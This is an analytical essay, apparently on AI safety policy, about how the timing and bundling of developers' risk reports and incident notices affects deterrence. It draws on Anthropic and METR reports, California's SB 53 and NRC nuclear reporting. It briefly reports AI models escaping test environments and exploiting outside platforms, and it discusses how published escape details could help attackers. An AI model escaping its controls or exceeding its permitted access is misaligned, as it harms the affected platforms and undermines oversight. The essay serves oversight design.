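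Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in mid-August, so the gap must have begun by mid-September 2025 at the latest. The February report therefore appeared after the gap had begun, and its rating did not take the gap into account. A shorter reporting interval would not by itself have corrected this, because a company can't disclose a fault it hasn't found, but more frequent checks of whether the filters were running might have. The case also complicates the assumption that a developer always knows its own record, since Anthropic didn't know about this fault. But its ignorance had none of the deterrent value that bundling relies on, because no outside evaluator was withholding the evidence.

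Not every reader trusted the company less afterwards. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but had changed his mind, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to. He called the report a moderately positive update overall, assuming the company had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed. He is unusually well informed, though, and most customers will never read a 186-page document.

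### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The section on automated research was the hardest part of the August report to judge. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. According to the public report, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read a private version.

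*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

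Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. But a reader who learns only that the figure is below two can't tell 1.97 from 1.2, and a company at 1.97 may cross the threshold within weeks. The public version lost this information because it was summarised, not because it was delayed. If the same sentence had been published every month, readers would have learned no more until the company crossed the threshold.

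In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

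This was the second time METR had criticised the same part of a risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. Outside review seems to have improved a report after publication, but it did not prevent a similar problem in the next one. This may be partly because the quantity is hard to measure. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

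Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research between the two reports, which makes them harder to compare. If a company can change a threshold between reports, readers need to know how the later results compare with the old threshold. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to justify any material change to their framework within 30 days.

Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The dates alone don't show whether the outside reviews forced the admission. Anthropic had been able to read and redact METR's work before publication, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate legal reason to disclose risks.

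### What outside reviewers could tell the public

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since evidence of how one company accelerates its research may help a rival do the same. But without the redacted evidence, readers can't check METR's judgement and have to rely on it.

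METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Without that right, readers of a clean report could not tell whether nothing was wrong or the company had removed the problem.

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had seen much less for this review than for the redacted one, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of a company's openness unless readers also know how much the company showed the reviewer.

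METR published its verdict on automated research 83 days after the August report and almost four months after the end of the period the report covered. Until then, anyone who relied on Anthropic's own wording had the less informative version. The delay allowed a more careful assessment, and Anthropic already had most of the evidence because METR had received it from the company.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 29 April 2026, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate sections on the timing, redaction and external review of risk reports. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, so this power had not yet produced any evidence about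 that report.

The timing of OpenAI's voluntary safety reviews depends more on events than on dates. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review that must take place before staff start using a research model, and again before release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because each step requires a review, a new model can't go unexamined for months, as it might under a fixed calendar. However, outsiders learn less from these reviews unless the company publishes the results, and they can't easily notice a missed review if they don't know when a model has moved to the next stage.

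### Late and missing reports

Outsiders have publicly complained about missing documents at least twice. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for its latest models. The other complaint was about Anthropic, whose policy requires some disclosures in addition to scheduled risk reports. If the company publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than any in its latest report, it must publish a discussion of how that model affects the risks. A post on the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic failed to do this when it gave outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview.

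That complaint calls for caution, because an AI-generated article credited to Smith and a research desk summarises the post and cites no other source. The complaint also depends on whether giving selected partners access counts as public deployment. If it doesn't, the company may not have broken a promise, but readers still lacked the analysis when outsiders first gained access to the model.

Both complaints are about documents that should have been public, probably because anyone can check a company's website for a missing report. Monitoring of that duty is therefore almost perfect. Only the Office of Emergency Services can tell whether and when a developer has sent its quarterly summary, so the absence of complaints about those summaries is no evidence that developers have sent them on time.

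The public also has no official count of incident notices until California publishes its first anonymised summary, due from 1 January 2027. That summary could mislead readers who take it for a count of everything that went wrong. If every intrusion in 2026 fell below the law's threshold, the summary would be correct to report no critical incidents, but it would leave out all of those intrusions.

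### How regulators, customers and investors reacted

Governments have reacted most visibly. On 18 November California released recommendations for a stronger law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links them to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The proposals would expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, was one of four outside experts who advised on the proposals.

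This looks like joint punishment, since the new rules would apply even to companies that had no incidents. But tighter rules aren't the pure loss that the theorem assumes. If they prevent accidents, the public gains, and developers that already test thoroughly may lose little. The proposals also followed incidents that had become public outside SB 53's confidential channel, so the government was responding to news of serious events, not to a reporting schedule.

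Nobody appears to have measured whether customers left Anthropic after the August report, or OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. Even a fall in sales would be hard to interpret, because new models, prices and shortages of computing power also affect demand. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on a stock exchange in August, so there was no daily price to show how investors responded. The central quantity in the 1991 theorem, the payoff that a developer loses after a bad signal, is therefore still unknown for this industry.

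### Why the record cannot settle the question

No comparison yet isolates the effect of reporting frequency on developers' conduct. Anthropic chose to publish periodic reports, and a company that volunteers for this may also be more careful in other ways. Its two reports came out under different versions of its policy, while its models' capabilities were changing rapidly. If the next report shows fewer faults, the cause could be better safeguards, a different threshold or less thorough checking.

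Researchers will find hardly any developers that face only California's slower reporting deadline, so the effect of the states' different deadlines will be hard to study. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but the same companies operate in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the laws to act as a single national standard, and a developer that must inform New York within three days gains little by waiting another twelve to inform California.

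Another possible comparison is between developers above and below the revenue threshold, since those with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to send the quarterly summaries. But very few companies train models of this size, and those just below the threshold may differ from the largest in their staff, products and finances. The summaries are also confidential, so independent researchers couldn't see what had changed.

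Studies of American companies' financial reporting could compare firms that moved to more frequent reporting at different times. That comparison isn't possible for SB 53, which took effect for every developer it covers on the same day. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the models, the incidents and public attention were all changing that year.

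## Which AI safety information to release at once and which to bundle

Regulators have to set reporting dates before anyone can measure how those dates affect AI developers. They can use the 1991 theorem as a guide, but only if they also consider how the information helps people fix faults. In the model that Pearce and colleagues used, a signal matters only as evidence of how the players behaved. A report of a fault in an AI system also lets the developer repair it and other companies check their own systems for the same problem.

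### Weighing the saving against late warnings

If an audience sees each month's result at once, very patient developers lose g/(l − 1) a month to mistaken punishment. If it sees t months together, they lose 1/t of that. Bundling therefore saves each developer

(g/(l − 1)) × (1 − 1/t) a month.

To estimate the cost, write w for the chance that a month brings a fault others need to know about, and H for the harm done by each month's delay in warning them. A fault in the first month of a block comes out t − 1 months late, and one in the last month comes out on time. The average delay is (t − 1)/2 months, so bundling costs about

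w × H × (t − 1)/2 a month.

In the example with common failures, g/(l − 1) is 8. Suppose that half of all months bring a fault worth a warning, and that results come out every four months. Bundling then saves each developer $6 million a month and costs 0.75 × H, where H is the harm per developer for each month that a warning is late. Bundling is therefore worthwhile only if H is below $8 million. If two developers share a record, H is half the total harm. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers.

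Each month added to a block saves less than the one before, while the average delay keeps growing. The best block length therefore falls quickly as late warnings become more harmful.

| Harm from each month's delay (H) | Best block | Net gain a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2 months | 2.0 |
| 16 or more | No bundling | 0 |

H depends heavily on how many people are exposed. Suppose 20 companies use a tool with a security flaw, each has a 2 per cent chance a month of a break-in that costs $20 million, and a warning would prevent half of these break-ins. H is then 4. If 200 companies use the tool, H is 40, and the results should come out at once.

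The risk of irreversible harm rules out bundling. If a month's delay adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion, H is already 10. A disaster that kills people or leaves a model permanently out of control could be far worse. The saving from bundling cannot exceed what cooperation earns, which is 10 a month in the example, but the harm has no such limit.

The test understates the case for bundling when evidence is very weak, because monthly disclosure then can't sustain any testing, and bundling might prevent some faults as well as delay the warnings about others. But the test also favors bundling by assuming that it produces a saving. There is no saving if the developer can see its own running record, and hardly any if customers can easily switch to a rival. A regulator should check both points before applying the test.

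### A serious incident

Bundling helps least after a serious incident that investigators can trace to one developer, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers. The developer may well also be the first to know about the incident.

In the example with rare faults, monthly disclosure costs a careful developer only 2 a month. A yearly report with a threshold of four faults would recover 1.4 of that, but it would delay warnings by an average of five and a half months. If a fault occurs in one month out of ten, the yearly report is worthwhile only if H is below about $2.5 million. Even then, the developer would have to be unaware of its own incidents and have a monthly discount factor of at least 0.975. A company that expects a competitor to overtake it within months would have a lower discount factor than that.

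A developer can send a short notice of an incident at once and correct it later. The main argument for waiting, that early accounts are often wrong, is therefore a reason to require updates rather than to delay the first warning.

### Measurements in a periodic risk report

Periodic risk reports contain many noisy measurements, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Noise alone would favor bundling, but the theorem gives a developer no reason to delay these results, because each report covers only that developer, which ran most of the tests itself and already knows what they showed.

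Results from outside evaluators are different if the developer can't predict them, especially if they only show an average for the whole industry. A late warning may also do little harm here, since other companies have little to repair after a small fall in a refusal rate. With H at 1 and the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the best block is six months long.

An evaluator will sometimes find a result too alarming to hold until the end of a block. It could release only such results at once and hold the rest. The developer could then infer from the lack of an alert that nothing extreme had happened, but would learn little from this if extreme results are rare. In the two-month example, half of all months were failures even with careful testing. If the evaluator issues an alert only for the worst 2 per cent of months, then after a January without an alert, the chance that January was a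 failure falls from 50 to 49 per cent, and the penalty needed to deter skipping in February rises from 32 to about 32.7.

Even when the developer knows the results, a quarterly schedule gives staff time to check them and eases short-term pressure on the safety team. These are reasons to publish all the monthly results every quarter, not just a summary.

### A framework review

A developer's safety framework is the promise itself, so outsiders don't have to infer a change to it from noisy evidence. The company knows when it has raised a threshold or dropped a test, and anyone who reads the new version can see it, so bundling such changes would have no benefit.

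It would also make results from before and after a change harder to compare. The developer should therefore publish a change before it takes effect and report its results under both the old and new rules for a while. California's law allows developers to publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

Deciding whether the framework works takes longer and benefits from accumulated evidence. At the fault rates in the rare-fault example, a rule that flags any developer with a fault in a given month flags 30 per cent of careless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones. A rule that requires three or more faults in a year flags 75 per cent of the careless and 11 per cent of the careful. A yearly review can therefore find weak safeguards that a monthly one would miss, even if the monthly results were already public.

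The calculation assumes that the twelve months are comparable. If a company replaced its main model three times during the year, data from the early months may be of little use in assessing the current model. A serious incident or a much more capable model should therefore trigger an earlier review.

### Fast warnings and slow judgement in nuclear power

Under a two-speed arrangement, the developer immediately sends a confidential notice to an authority, which warns anyone who needs to act. The public judges the developer later, on its accumulated record. Suppose that each month's delay in a public warning would do harm of H = 20, which is too much for bundling to be worthwhile. If the authority can prevent nine-tenths of this harm by warning a few companies privately, H falls to 2 and four-month blocks are worthwhile again.

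The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, already handles safety information on several timescales. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the deadlines for event notices. The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes the slower parts, which belong to its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP).

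| What the NRC receives or produces | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a plant has declared an emergency | Within one hour |
| Notice of a shutdown that the plant's technical rules require | Within four hours |
| Notice of a seriously degraded safety barrier | Within eight hours |
| Performance indicators for each plant | Every quarter |
| Overall assessment of each plant | Every year |

The NRC says it needs immediate notices because it may have to act at once to protect the public, and because it needs accurate information if people become worried. The first notice can be incomplete. While the event continues, the plant's operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of further assessments and any plant behaviour the operator doesn't understand.

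Plant operators compile the quarterly indicators themselves. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which allows a fair comparison between plants that ran for different lengths of time. The NRC compares each indicator with fixed thresholds and gives it a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. Inspectors check the operators' figures and look for problems that the indicators miss. At the end of the year, the agency publishes an assessment of the past twelve months and holds a public meeting. Poor results lead first to extra inspections and eventually to an order to shut down.

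The NRC's manual *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) contains rules much like the thresholds in the theory. Inspectors identify a pattern in human performance only after 20 findings over four quarters, and the pattern becomes a formal issue only if it appears in three assessment letters in a row. A single finding is enough if it suggests that workers don't feel free to raise safety concerns. The NRC can respond to a confirmed serious finding without waiting for the next quarterly review.

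A plant's bad quarter also continues to count if the indicator returns to green before the agency has completed its extra inspection.

This precedent shows that a regulator can use both fast notices and slow assessments, but not that bundling improves conduct. The plants know their own indicators and the NRC responds to each plant separately, so the system doesn't rely on either of the conditions that make bundling valuable in the 1991 theorem.

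According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in the best of five performance categories for 2025 and the other five in the second. We can't tell from the figures alone whether the plants are well run or the thresholds are lenient. The NRC had about four decades of operating experience to draw on when it designed this assessment process. AI regulators have much less, and the models they oversee may change several times within an assessment year.

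The precedent gives even less support to confidentiality, because nuclear event notices are public. The NRC posts new ones on its website every working morning (Lochbaum 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*), and its archive, *Event Notification Reports*, goes back to 1999.

### How confidential notices could fail

A confidential notice prevents harm only if the authority acts on it. In the example above, private warnings reduced H from 20 to 2. If the authority passed on only half of them, H would be 11, which is above the limit of 8 for four-month blocks. The NRC has staff on duty day and night to receive its notices. California has not yet decided how to sort AI incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the early design choices that will shape the state's oversight for years.

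Even an experienced regulator can change how closely it inspects. In March, the NRC (2026) approved changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, citing the industry's strong performance. It kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effects of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. Outsiders can debate this for nuclear power partly because they can see the notices and the plants' records. They couldn't tell whether an AI authority was ignoring notices that it kept secret. The authority could limit this problem by setting a fixed date for each notice to become public, unless it publishes a reason for waiting longer.

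Leaks would be another problem. A notice with a 5 per cent chance of leaking each month has a 46 per cent chance of leaking within a year. If it leaked, the public would react to the incident anyway, perhaps more strongly because the authority had kept it quiet. The leaker might also release only the most damaging or most flattering part. Nuclear plants must tell the NRC about a safety event within four hours if they plan a news release about it, which helps keep the press from surprising the agency. An AI authority could adopt the same rule, and publish the full notice as soon as any part of it became public.

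The accumulated record must be complete when it is published. The rule that flags three or more faults in a year catches 75 per cent of careless developers, but it would catch only 28 per cent if a developer could leave out two faults as unimportant. The authority should therefore decide what the record must contain before anyone knows the results. The NRC publishes the statistics and findings behind its colour ratings, and it generally reserves fines for conduct such as wilfully misreporting required information.

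The developer wrote the notice, so none of these precautions changes what it knows. When developers report their own incidents, releasing some information at once and bundling the rest may protect sensitive details or give investigators time, but it can't produce the saving in the 1991 theorem.

An authority could restore that saving by basing its judgement on an outside evaluator's findings and withholding those findings from the developer. But the developer can't repair a fault it doesn't know about. With six-month blocks and the same illustrative numbers, secrecy is worthwhile only if an unrepaired fault does less than $5.3 million of harm a month. The evaluator could reduce the harm by sending the developer the same number of suggested repairs every month, whatever it found, although the seriousness of the suggestions would still reveal something about the findings. If a fault is dangerous,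 the evaluator should tell the developer immediately, even though this weakens deterrence.

### The reply from defenders of full public disclosure

People who want every notice published at once can point to the NRC, which publishes notices within days but bases its overall assessment on a full year. An authority can therefore publish immediately and still take its time to judge. Immediate publication also reaches small companies that an authority might forget to warn, and lets outsiders see whether the authority is doing its job. In the one laboratory experiment that directly tested delayed signals, the delay reduced cooperation.

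But the public isn't bound by the NRC's rules. After one alarming notice, customers may abandon several developers, including careful ones. A delay would help only if customers judged the complete record more calmly, and nobody has shown that they would. Publishing the usual rate of such incidents next to each notice might prevent overreaction as well as a delay would, without holding back the warning.

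Security is a better reason to withhold information. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape elsewhere before other developers had fixed the weakness. The NRC withholds the details of its security findings at nuclear plants but publishes the cover letters of the inspection reports. An AI authority could likewise publish at once which company had an incident, when it happened and how serious it was, but hold back the technical details until the affected companies had fixed the weakness. In a few cases, even the short notice might help attackers find the weakness, and the authority would have to delay that too.

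Full disclosure also requires deciding which events deserve a notice. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notices of non-emergency events. The agency's commissioners told their staff in 2021 to draft a new rule. According to Sieracki's *50.72 Proposed Rule*, they attached the condition that plants must not shift the work of gathering and reporting the information onto the NRC's resident inspectors. The staff then proposed dropping some of the notices. In July 2026 the eCFR still listed four-hour and eight-hour notices for non-emergency events.

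AI regulators will face the same dispute. An added difficulty is that a company that must publish every fault it finds has a reason to look less hard, and a confidential channel might make it more candid. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. In the nuclear industry, inspectors also look for faults, so the public record doesn't depend entirely on what a company chooses to look for.
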